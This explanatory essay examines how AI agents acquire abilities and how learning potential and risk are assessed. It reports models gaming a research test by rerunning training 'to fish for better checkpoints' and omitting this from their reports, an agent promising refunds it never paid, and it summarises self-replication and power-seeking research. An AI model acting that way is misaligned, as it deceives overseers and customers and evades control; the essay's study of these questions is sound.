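Tao and colleagues also let the agent revise the instructions for improving skill files, which can themselves be a skill file. Without this step, the pass rate was 55.9 percent, slightly below the rate for files written by people. So the agent improved its ability to make tools as well as the tools themselves. It had no access to the scoring, so it could not raise its marks by changing how they were calculated.

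Other systems rewrite their own software. The one described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts from a single programming agent, which consists of a model with frozen weights and the code that controls how it works. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on a benchmark. It archives working versions even if they aren't the best so far, since a mediocre one may lead to a good one later. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it relies on benchmark results instead of proofs.

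After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, up from 20 percent. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that produces several solutions and chooses among them.

The agent programmed better at the end than at the start, although its weights hadn't changed. On the conditional analysis, the model could already do everything it did at the end, under conditions that its first harness didn't provide. Choosing the best of several solutions, for example, turns an occasional success into a regular one. If the agent's code is part of it, though, the agent as a whole acquired an ability by its own work and kept it. The two descriptions are compatible. Someone who measured only the first version would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do.

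Another question is what counts as *its own* code. The researchers' search procedure chose which agents to modify and which to keep, and the agents couldn't alter it. A plant breeder who selects the best seedlings contributes a good deal to the result, even though the plants do the growing. Some other systems give the agent more of this work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent called Live-SWE-Agent adds to its own tools while working on a problem, without a separate development stage beforehand.

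### Producing an ability in another model

An agent with enough computing power can also build a tool that is itself a model. For example, it could collect recordings of Georgian speech and train a small model to transcribe them. The agent would then be the teacher, with the active power, and the small model would undergo the change. In Vetter's terms, this is an iterated potentiality in which the learner is someone else, like that of the unmusical man whose daughter could learn the violin. The agent gains a tool, but its own hearing doesn't improve.

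AI systems can now train other models by known methods. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents could check whether a proposal worked because public benchmarks measured each kind of behaviour. Their best methods brought significant reductions.

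Inventing a training method that works better than existing ones is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The test used a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

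Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human researchers. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of their improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

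The models had trouble getting the method to work even when the idea was available to them. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published technique. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper.

This was one technique and a few attempts, so it can't show how often models would succeed at invention in general. It does fit the other evidence, in which agents did well at producing abilities when they could quickly and reliably test whether each step had helped. Training experiments are slow and noisy, and here the agents themselves made the test less reliable. For now, people also still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, while AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects,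 according to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Money, computing power and access

A transcription program is useful for little besides transcription, whereas fifty dollars could buy the program, a Georgian dictionary, or something unrelated to Georgian. The money isn't an ability to do any one thing, and what it adds depends on how the agent spends it. If the agent hires a transcriber, it can get the job done, but it doesn't gain the transcriber's ability by paying for the work.

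Computing power can be more closely connected to the agent's own abilities, since the agent may use it to work longer or to run several copies of itself. Access to an account often only removes an obstacle. Suppose an agent knows how to search a company's archive but has no password. Getting the password teaches it nothing about searching, but lets it use an ability it already had, much as removing the pillar lets Aristotle's roof fall.

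Because a general resource serves so many ends, it makes sense to value it by averaging over them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) did this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, where they define an agent's power in a situation as its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each goal assigns a reward to every situation the agent could be in. The definition is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

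Here s is the agent's current situation and R(s) is the reward it gets there. V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards under the best possible plan. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. E is the average over all the goals under consideration, and the fraction at the front converts the long-run total into an amount per step.

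Suppose an agent can move to one of three places and must then stay there. Each place has a reward drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. The best of the three rewards is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³. The average of the best reward is therefore

1 − ∫₀¹ x³ dx = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

If the agent can reach only one place, it must take the reward there, which averages 1/2. Having three options instead of one therefore raises its power from 1/2 to 3/4, before anyone specifies its goal. With n options the average is n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less. A fourth would raise the average only to 4/5.

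The result depends on the rewards being independent. If the three places always had the same reward, the choice would add nothing and the average would stay at 1/2. An agent whose money could buy three brands of the same program would be in roughly this position. The figure therefore depends as much on the range of goals, which someone has to choose, as on the agent's options.

The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. The best, middle and worst of three such rewards average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so an agent that picked among the three places at random would average 1/2, no better than if it had no choice. If it picked the best place half the time and otherwise chose at random between the other two, it would average 9/16. Similarly, the agents that left the right skill files unopened had more options than they could use. Power in this sense describes how good the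 agent's position is, and an agent that plans badly may gain little from a very good position.

Some things are hard to get even with general resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of uranium enrichment, which an AI system may be able to explain without being able to supply the centrifuges. In such cases, whether anyone would sell to an agent may be a better guide to what it could do than how much money it has.

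### Can agents get resources for themselves?

An agent may be able to spend money well without being able to acquire it, or the reverse. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. They divided these skills into four components: acquiring resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. The benchmark had 86 tasks in 20 families.

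The results varied widely within the components. The models could start servers rented from cloud companies, but they struggled with the identity checks that many financial and computing providers require. They could copy out model weights when the security was simple and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to set up copies that would run reliably for long. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted.

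An even chance of success within ten attempts is a low bar, because it takes a success rate of only about 6.7 percent per attempt if the attempts are independent. For acquiring resources, though, one success may be enough, because an account stays open once the agent has opened it. But the agent may not get ten attempts at an identity check, since a supplier can block an applicant after the second. To sustain itself, an agent would also need all four components to work together, and success on separate tasks doesn't show that they would.

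The identity checks are an unusual failure because a person needs no skill to pass one, only a passport. The model lacks the legal standing that the check requires, and would have to forge the evidence or persuade someone to help. A cooperative person removes the obstacle, so the model can do far better on this task with an accomplice than alone.

These models are well behind current ones. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though in simplified conditions. In 2026, as CSIS notes, agents from more than one developer also left their test environments, so controlled tests are no longer the only evidence.

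Research on whether AI systems can earn money has mostly used small businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, more than the one person who tried the task, but in some runs it misunderstood a delivery, never recovered and sold almost nothing. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on a later version of the simulation, partly by promising simulated customers refunds that it never paid.

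Real customers were harder to handle. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent found suppliers and answered requests, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the agent let staff talk it into discounts and sold some goods below cost. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools for tracking costs and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Because the models and tools changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

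## How can the ability to learn new skills be measured?

A shop's profits show how well an agent runs that shop, but much less about how quickly it could learn to run a bakery, because a system can be good at one job without being good at learning others. Most tests of AI systems also measure present competence, and making them longer or harder doesn't make them measure the ability to learn.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) call such tests static and note that most standard intelligence tests are static too. A quick learner with little schooling may get a low score, because a static test measures what people have already learned. A high score can also mislead. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that two researchers wrote in 2003 to answer particular kinds of IQ question. It averaged 96 on twelve tests, close to the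 human average, but nobody would expect it to learn a trade, as a person with that score could.

### Using a map and making one

Even a complete test of what two systems can do now can miss a difference in their ability to learn. Wu shows this with two systems that store the same map of six places and the passages between them. Both use the same search procedure, so both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before.

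Each system then receives reports about a new network connecting the same six places, covering whether each of the fifteen possible links exists. The mapmaker records the reports as a new map, while the map user ignores them and keeps the old one. The two systems had given the same answer to every question about the old map, so those questions could not have shown which one could make a new map.

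Wu's first proposition states this generally. Let r be the map a system has stored, d a set of reports that fits only one map, and v(r, x) the answer the system gives to question x when it has r stored. Both systems start with the same correct map, r₀, and differ only in the procedure U that updates it:

Map user: U(r, d) = r

Mapmaker: U(r, d) = the map that d describes

Before any reports arrive, both systems answer v(r₀, x) to every question x. If the reports then describe a different network, the correct answer to at least one question changes. The mapmaker gets that question right, while the map user still answers from r₀ and gets it wrong. So a system can use a map perfectly without being able to acquire another.

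The second proposition is about the form in which information arrives. Wu imagines devices that may or may not have each of four parts (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge), which makes sixteen kinds. One of six rules determines which devices belong to a category. The table shows how each rule classifies four of the devices.

| Rule | Gate only | Gate, shield, charge | Trigger, shield, charge | Trigger, gate |
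|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | no | no | yes | no |
| Trigger or gate, and charge | no | yes | yes | no |
| Trigger and no shield | no | no | no | yes |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | yes | no | no | yes |
| Charge and no shield | no | no | no | no |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | no | yes | yes | yes |

No two rows are the same, so someone who knows the six candidates and sees the labels of these four devices can work out the rule and classify the other twelve. (Wu's own set has six devices, but these four are enough.) A hypothetical system might adopt any of the six rules when someone states it in full, but keep its old rule when it gets only labelled devices. It could learn from statements but not from examples, which is an extreme version of the unevenness in the *CL-bench* results.

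Wu generalises the argument in a table of five kinds of evidence.

| What the evidence establishes | What one can conclude | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations | It can recognise that thing across those variations | It can learn to distinguish new things |
| It applies a rule or structure by a sound method | It can classify and infer throughout the method's range, including in untested cases | It can discover the rule or structure |
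| It repeatedly learns from complete statements | It can learn when given such statements | It can learn from examples |
| It repeatedly learns from observations that identify the answer | It can learn from such observations | It can choose which observations to make |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned across certain interruptions | It can retain things under those conditions | It can retain them for longer or in other conditions |

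A system can do well on one row and badly on another. One system might keep a map for years but be unable to make one, while another might make an accurate map but lose it within an hour. A system can also learn well from examples but be bad at choosing them. Suppose two copies of a learner can each ask for sixteen labels. One asks about every kind of device once. The other asks sixteen times about the device with no features. Because none of the six rules includes that device, the second copy learns nothing from the answers.

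These proofs show only that such pairs of systems are possible, not that any real model is like the map user. Wu accepts that skilled performance can still be some evidence of an ability to learn. For people it is often good evidence, because someone who knows chemistry must have learned it. It is weaker evidence for a language model, because the model's knowledge came from a training procedure that usually isn't running when someone uses the model. That procedure may be excellent at learning chemistry even if the finished model is poor at learning anything.

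This is one reason Wu demands that anyone claiming a capacity specify what has it, when, for what range of tasks, and with what inputs and resources. "This model can learn Tarn" specifies only the tasks, and only roughly. A fuller claim would be that the released weights, in a particular harness, can now solve 80 percent of new sorting problems in Tarn after reading the manual and spending ten dollars on computing. A tester could check this claim, but replacing the manual with a folder of programs would test a different one.

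### Potential as speed and likelihood

A claim of that kind covers one skill. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) look for general definitions that would apply to any machine. They start by observing that people usually judge animals, including one another, by what they could become. They describe a potential ability in terms of how quickly and how probably the subject would attain the ability.

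One simple way to express this is as a probability:

potential(m, a, t) = Σ p(E) × Pr(m acquires a by time t in E)

Here m is the machine, a is the ability and E is an environment, including any teaching the machine gets there. The weight p(E) is the chance that the machine is in that environment, and the sum covers all the environments considered.

The weights given to different environments can change which machine has more potential. Suppose one machine has a 90 percent chance of learning Tarn within a week from a tutor but only a 10 percent chance from a book, while another has a 60 percent chance either way. If tutors and books are equally likely, the first machine scores 50 percent and the second scores 60. If four machines in five get a tutor, the first scores 74 percent and the second still scores 60. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe emphasise this dependence on the distribution of environments.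 A machine therefore has no single amount of potential unless we assume how likely it is to be in each environment.

They also distinguish permanent from temporal potentials. An earlier report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe, 2012), calls temporal potentials transitory. One natural way to draw this distinction in the formula is to specify whether "acquires" means having the ability at some moment before t or having it and keeping it. A model that can write Tarn only while the manual is in its prompt would then have a temporal potential, and one that developers could fine-tune to write it would have something closer to a permanent potential.

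### What a universal computer could learn

Computers pose a special difficulty for any definition of this kind. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether such a machine could acquire any ability, if we ignore speed and educate it properly. If its education can include ready-made programs, it could acquire any ability a program can have. An old laptop with enough storage could then potentially do whatever the best language model does, because someone could copy the model onto it. Every universal computer would have the same potential abilities, so nobody could use potential to rank them, and the triviality problem would arise even without a long chain of steps.

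A time limit removes many of these abilities. The laptop might take days to produce each word, so it couldn't hold a conversation within an hour. Some methods would take far longer. A computer could in principle find the best opening move in chess by following every possible game to its end, but no existing computer would ever finish.

Someone who loads a finished program into a machine has done the learning in advance, much like the translator who dictates a Georgian letter. A tester can exclude such help by allowing only certain lessons, such as examples without programs, and by limiting their length. A length limit also restricts how many different things a machine can learn. The mapmaker's fifteen yes-or-no reports can distinguish 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible maps. Fourteen reports have only 2¹⁴ possible outcomes, so a machine that always responds to the same reports in the same way could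 end up with at most 16,384 different maps, half of the total, even if it is a universal computer.

A length limit isn't enough, because a program that sorts names may be shorter than the examples needed to teach sorting. The content of the lessons and the time allowed also need limits. With all three limits in place, two universal computers can differ greatly in what they could learn, because one may already contain a good learning procedure that the other lacks.

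In his account of AI evaluation, Hernández-Orallo treats anything that takes a test as a system with bounded resources. He adds that some abilities seem to depend on others. For example, it is hard to multiply without being able to add. So the order of lessons may matter as well as their length. In 2016 he described the theory of potential intelligence as still at a very early stage.

### Chollet's measure of efficiency

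The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a related measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Leaving out the weights and averages in his full formula, efficiency on one task is roughly

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

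*Priors* are the relevant information a system has before it meets the task. *Experience* is the relevant new information it gets while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when situations in the test differ so much from those in the lessons that repeating what worked before isn't enough. A system scores well if it reaches a given level of skill on a difficult task with little relevant information.

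The priors matter because a system that needs few examples may have started with more relevant knowledge. Suppose two models reach the same level of skill in Tarn, and the generalisation was equally difficult for both. The first started with priors of 0.1 on some scale and needed 0.3 of experience. The second had been trained on a very similar language, so it started with priors of 0.5 and needed only 0.1 of experience. Although the second needed a third as much experience, its priors and experience total 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the first. Chollet's ratio therefore ranks the second model lower, even though it would be the better choice for someone who only wants a Tarn program soon.

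Nobody can calculate this ratio exactly for a real model. Chollet defines its quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that solve the task, and no general procedure can find those lengths. It is also very hard to tell how much relevant information training has put into a model's weights.

Chollet therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, intended to keep priors and experience small and similar for every test-taker. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas about things such as objects and shapes.

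The test worked well for several years, but models have since come close to the maximum score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that recent models had in effect practised for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. The foundation doesn't know whether the practice was deliberate. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the model would then need to learn much less during the test. In Chollet's terms, the model would have more priors, but its score would still look like a measure of quick learning.

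A correct grid may also be weak evidence that the model has learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can reuse the rule it inferred in closely related puzzles. This is a sensible check for any test of learning, since someone who has acquired a skill should be able to use it more than once.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses small video games instead of single puzzles. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. They aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by trying things, so the games test how well players choose what to observe, as well as how well they learn from it.

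Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine things the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They ran programs that acted at random for up to a million steps, to check that luck alone couldn't complete any level after the first. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

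A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with people playing the game for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system gets 100 percent if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The best AI model scored 0.51 percent at launch, on games the foundation had not published. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. The foundation published its results for the year on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in another setup, called a provider adapter, and that Tufa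 Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. So within nine months, AI went from failing almost completely at these games to learning them in as few actions as people do.

But the scores depended heavily on the setup. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write its theory of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its next moves. The table shows scores for the same weights in different setups. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores are on published games, and both GPT-6 Astra scores come from an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes.

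| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | without Schema | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | with Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | 99.9% |

Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which Sol had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This accounts for part of Sol's gain, but a second run is unlikely to explain a rise of 82 points. Schema gave the model a method for investigating an unfamiliar game, and the model apparently used it well. As with the agent that rewrote its own code, someone who tested only the first setup would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do.

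The score also ignores everything a model does between actions, such as reasoning for an hour or using a tool. Counting actions makes sense when mistakes are dangerous or slow to undo, and it allows a fair comparison with people in the number of actions taken. But GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent cost $26,000, and a ranking by cost could differ greatly from a ranking by actions.

### Testing, teaching and testing again

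Psychologists can measure learning in people more directly, using dynamic assessment. In a common form, an examiner tests a pupil, teaches them for a while and tests them again with new questions. It builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the *zone of proximal development*, which covers what a child can't yet do alone but can do with help. As *E-Gotsky* (2019) explains, ordinary tests mainly measure the skills a pupil already has, while dynamic assessment tries to measure their potential to develop. Educators use it in subjects including mathematics and music, and with people from preschool age onwards.

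Suppose two pupils both score 40 on a reading test, and after the same lesson one scores 70 and the other 45. The ordinary test predicts the same future for both, whereas dynamic assessment, which includes the retest, predicts that the pupil who scored 70 will learn more over the coming year. A researcher could check whether the retest improves predictions by following many pupils and predicting their end-of-year marks, once from the first test alone and once from both tests. The retest may add little if the pupils who knew most at the start also gain most from the lesson.

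Gains are also harder to measure than scores. If chance typically moves each test score by 5 points, it moves the difference between a pupil's two scores by about √(5² + 5²), or 7 points. Comparing two pupils' gains involves four scores, so the typical error is 10 points. A pupil who was unlucky on the first test will probably do better on the second even if the lesson taught them nothing.

Legg and Hutter point out that dynamic tests take more of an examiner's time than static ones, because the examiner has to teach, and that examiners may be biased. They suggest that automating the examiner could solve both problems for machines. A tester can also copy a machine and give a lesson to only one of two copies. Any difference between their retests beyond chance must then come from the lesson. The tester can then try a different lesson on a fresh copy, which isn't possible with a child, who can't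 unlearn the first lesson. Repeating the whole procedure a hundred times reduces the typical error to a tenth if the runs are independent.

Some research on language models already resembles dynamic assessment. *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, compares an agent that has worked on earlier problems with an identical agent that hasn't, although the agent learns from experience and not from a teacher. *EducationQ* (2025) instead evaluates language models as teachers. If a pupil improves little, the teacher may have explained badly or the pupil may have learned slowly. Pairing every teacher with every pupil would help to separate these explanations, because a teacher or pupil with poor results in every pairing is probably the cause.

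### Two learning curves

One retest shows how much a learner gained from one amount of teaching, but the best learner after a short lesson may not be the best after a long one. A learning curve plots each learner's score against the amount of teaching, so it shows whether the best learner changes as teaching increases.

Imagine two models, Kestrel and Heron, that both solve 20 percent of Tarn problems before they have seen any Tarn. Researchers then give them worked examples. After n examples, their scores in percent are

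Kestrel: 20 + 40n/(n + 10)

Heron: 20 + 80n/(n + 100)

| Examples | Kestrel | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 40 | 52% | 43% |
| 80 | 56% | 56% |
| 400 | 59% | 84% |

Kestrel learns much faster at first but never scores above 60 percent, while Heron starts slowly and approaches 100 percent. A static test would rank them equal, a test that allowed 10 examples would favour Kestrel, and a test that allowed 400 would favour Heron. Their scores are equal at 80 examples, so a tester who happened to choose that number would conclude that they learn equally well.

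If models are ranked by how many examples they need to reach a certain score, the ranking depends on the score chosen. Kestrel reaches 50 percent after 30 examples and Heron after 60, but only Heron reaches 70 percent, after 167 examples. If models are ranked by their average score over the whole course of teaching, the ranking depends on how many examples they have been given. Kestrel has the higher average until about 170 examples, long after Heron's score has overtaken Kestrel's, because the average still includes Heron's slow start.

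Each of these rankings is valid, because the better system depends on how many examples are available. Kestrel is better for a user who can paste in ten examples, and Heron is better for a company that owns thousands of Tarn programs. If an expert has to write the examples at $50 each, a $2,000 budget pays for 40 and Kestrel is the better choice. At $5 each, it pays for 400 and Heron is better.

The hardest case is when a tester has to stop early. After 40 examples, Heron is still 9 points behind, but Kestrel is levelling off. Between 20 and 40 examples, Kestrel gains about 5 points and Heron about 10. This suggests Heron will catch up, but it doesn't show where either curve will end, and with real scores the difference in gains could easily be noise. The tester could give both models more examples, or report only that Kestrel was ahead after 40.

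## Should risk be judged by what a system could acquire?

Kestrel and Heron, the two invented models that start equal and learn at different speeds, would get the same score on any test of present competence. Mistaking one for the other costs a customer some money if the skill is writing Tarn, but if the skill is breaking into a hospital's computers, someone has to decide whether equal scores today make the two models equally risky.

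Under a narrow standard, risk is judged by present competence, which is what a system can do now without first learning or obtaining anything. A wider standard also counts abilities the system could acquire, and gives each one more weight the more likely the system is to acquire it and the sooner it could do so.

### One manual, two models

Take two more invented models, B and C. Each succeeds at some harmful task in 5 percent of attempts. Somebody has written a manual for the task. If B gets the manual, it has an 80 percent chance of learning from it, after which it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it stays at 5 percent. C can't learn from manuals at all. B's chance of success with the manual is

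0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

If the manual is available in one deployment in ten, B's chance of success in a deployment picked at random is

0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.094

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the manual | 5% | 5% |
| With the manual | 49% | 5% |
| Manual in one deployment in ten | 9.4% | 5% |

So the narrow standard treats the models as equals, while on the wider one B is nearly twice as risky. More generally, if a system succeeds with probability p now, would succeed with probability p′ after learning, and has a probability q of learning before the attempt, then

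chance of success = p + q(p′ − p)

For B, q is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Someone who uses the narrow standard is in effect setting q to zero.

The 9.4 percent is an average across deployments. B succeeds 60 percent of the time in 8 percent of them and 5 percent of the time in the rest. Suppose the harm requires three successes in a row. B manages this in about 1.7 percent of deployments and C in about 0.0125 percent, so B is nearly 140 times as risky. If one success in ten tries is enough, B causes the harm in about 45 percent of deployments and C in about 40 percent, a small difference. Learning therefore adds most to the risk of harms that take many difficult steps, all of which have to work.

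How quickly a system can acquire an ability matters because people can retest the system. Suppose the manual reaches B the day after a test, and someone attempts the task once a day. The expected number of successes is 0.49 a day, or about 3 before a retest six days later and about 14 before one 29 days later. If B instead needed two months of study, monthly tests would show its score rising, and the narrow standard would work fairly well.

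But this holds only if the testers examine the copy that has been studying, because B's new ability may exist only in a prompt or a folder of notes. A tester who asks the developer for a fresh copy will measure 5 percent every month, no matter how much the deployed copies have learned.

A defender of the narrow standard could reply that testers should give B the manual and call the 49 percent B's present competence with the manual. That is sensible, and it produces the same number. But the defender would then be conceding most of the wider standard, because the testers would first have to think of the manual and then estimate how often B would have it.

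### When the system looks for the manual

In the example, the manual turns up by chance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a reason to think that some systems would seek it out. He considers systems that are very good at things like research or hacking, make plans, and understand how power over people and the world would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so if such a system has objectives its designers didn't intend, it will by default have a reason to gain power in ways they didn't intend either.

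Carlsmith's examples of this behaviour include gaining unauthorised capabilities and sources of information, as well as money and computing power. For a system that behaves this way, the one-in-ten figure is too low. If B finds the manual in half of its deployments, its chance of success rises from 9.4 to 27 percent. It is unclear whether present agents could get what they sought, since their record in tests of acquiring resources is uneven.

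New abilities can also change what a system tries to do. In Carlsmith's example, a man called Bob becomes more likely to consider robbing bank accounts once he learns how to hack into them. Suppose B attempts the harmful task at one opportunity in 100 while it is bad at it, and at one in 10 once it is good at it. Learning raises its success rate per attempt twelvefold, from 5 to 60 percent, but because B also tries ten times as often, its successes rise 120-fold, from 5 to 600 per 10,000 opportunities. A long record of good behaviour from before B read the manual would be poor evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

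The argument does not depend on learning, though. Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that the systems can modify themselves or learn after release, and a system that was already an excellent hacker could be dangerous without learning anything. He also complains that talk of "AGI" tends to confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. So the argument explains why acquirable abilities would make a system with bad aims more dangerous, but it gives no reason to worry more about a fast learner with harmless aims.

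Carlsmith's definition of full alignment comes close to the wider standard. He calls a system *fully* aligned, with respect to power-seeking, if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways, and *practically* aligned if no input it will in fact receive would do so. A manual is an input, so one that never reaches the system doesn't count against its practical alignment, which is Carlsmith's main concern. He thought dangerous improvements would be easier to prevent in systems whose weights stay fixed. That was reasonable in 2021, but agents with frozen weights can now improve considerably through notes, skill files and changes to their own code.

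Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He lists the step from bad objectives to power-seeking among the places where his argument is most likely to mislead. People with the same ambitions behave differently depending on how hard it would be to get power. Most would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque, but few would spend years on a company that probably won't make a billion dollars. An agent's interest in a manual would presumably also depend on whether getting it took one search or a month of risky effort.

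### How risk grows with capability

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why more capable systems are more dangerous. *Misalignment* means that a system works towards goals its developers didn't intend, and in the worst cases deceives them about it. More capable models are more likely to become badly misaligned without anyone noticing, partly because they can do more reasoning that people can't read. People also use them more, give them more access and check them less. And they are better at taking power or causing harm if they try.

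The article doesn't cover systems that learn after release, and some of its reasons apply to them more than others. Reading a manual immediately makes a system better at causing a particular harm. The owner may later give the system wider access after seeing how useful it has become. But reading a manual has little to do with how training produces hidden aims, so a model that gains a skill from its prompt is less worrying than a new model trained to the same level.

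The article's figures nevertheless give a strong argument for counting acquirable abilities. If developers took no special precautions, Redwood Research guesses that AI able to make AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. For AI that makes it ten times as fast the guess is about 5 percent, and for AI that fully automates the research it is 25 percent. Now suppose a system is at the threefold level and has a 10 percent chance of reaching the tenfold level before anyone reassesses it. Its expected risk is

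0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.725%

The expected speed-up has grown only from 3 to 3.7, but the expected risk has nearly tripled. This happens whenever risk rises faster than capability. An assessor who considers only the risk at the system's most likely level will therefore underestimate the expected risk. The inputs are rough guesses, as the article says, but the conclusion requires only that risk rise steeply.

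### Is everything potentially dangerous?

Coal tar has a very remote potentiality to take dye as silk does, since it would first have to go through a long chain of changes. Almost any computer has a potentiality to do harm through a similarly long chain. Judging risk by the abilities a system could acquire might therefore mean condemning everything.

Weighting each possibility by its probability avoids this problem. If the manual reached B in one deployment in a thousand, B's chance of success would be 5.04 percent, and B could be treated the same as C. Weighting is unreliable, however, for harms so severe that even a tiny probability of them outweighs everything else. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people has the same expected death toll as one certain death, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion by testing a model. But a possibility that remote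 probably applies to most models in much the same way, so it can't be a reason to choose one over another.

The complaint that estimates of future learning are weak is harder to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. An assessor who has to supply a value for q can pick one that gives the answer the developer wants.

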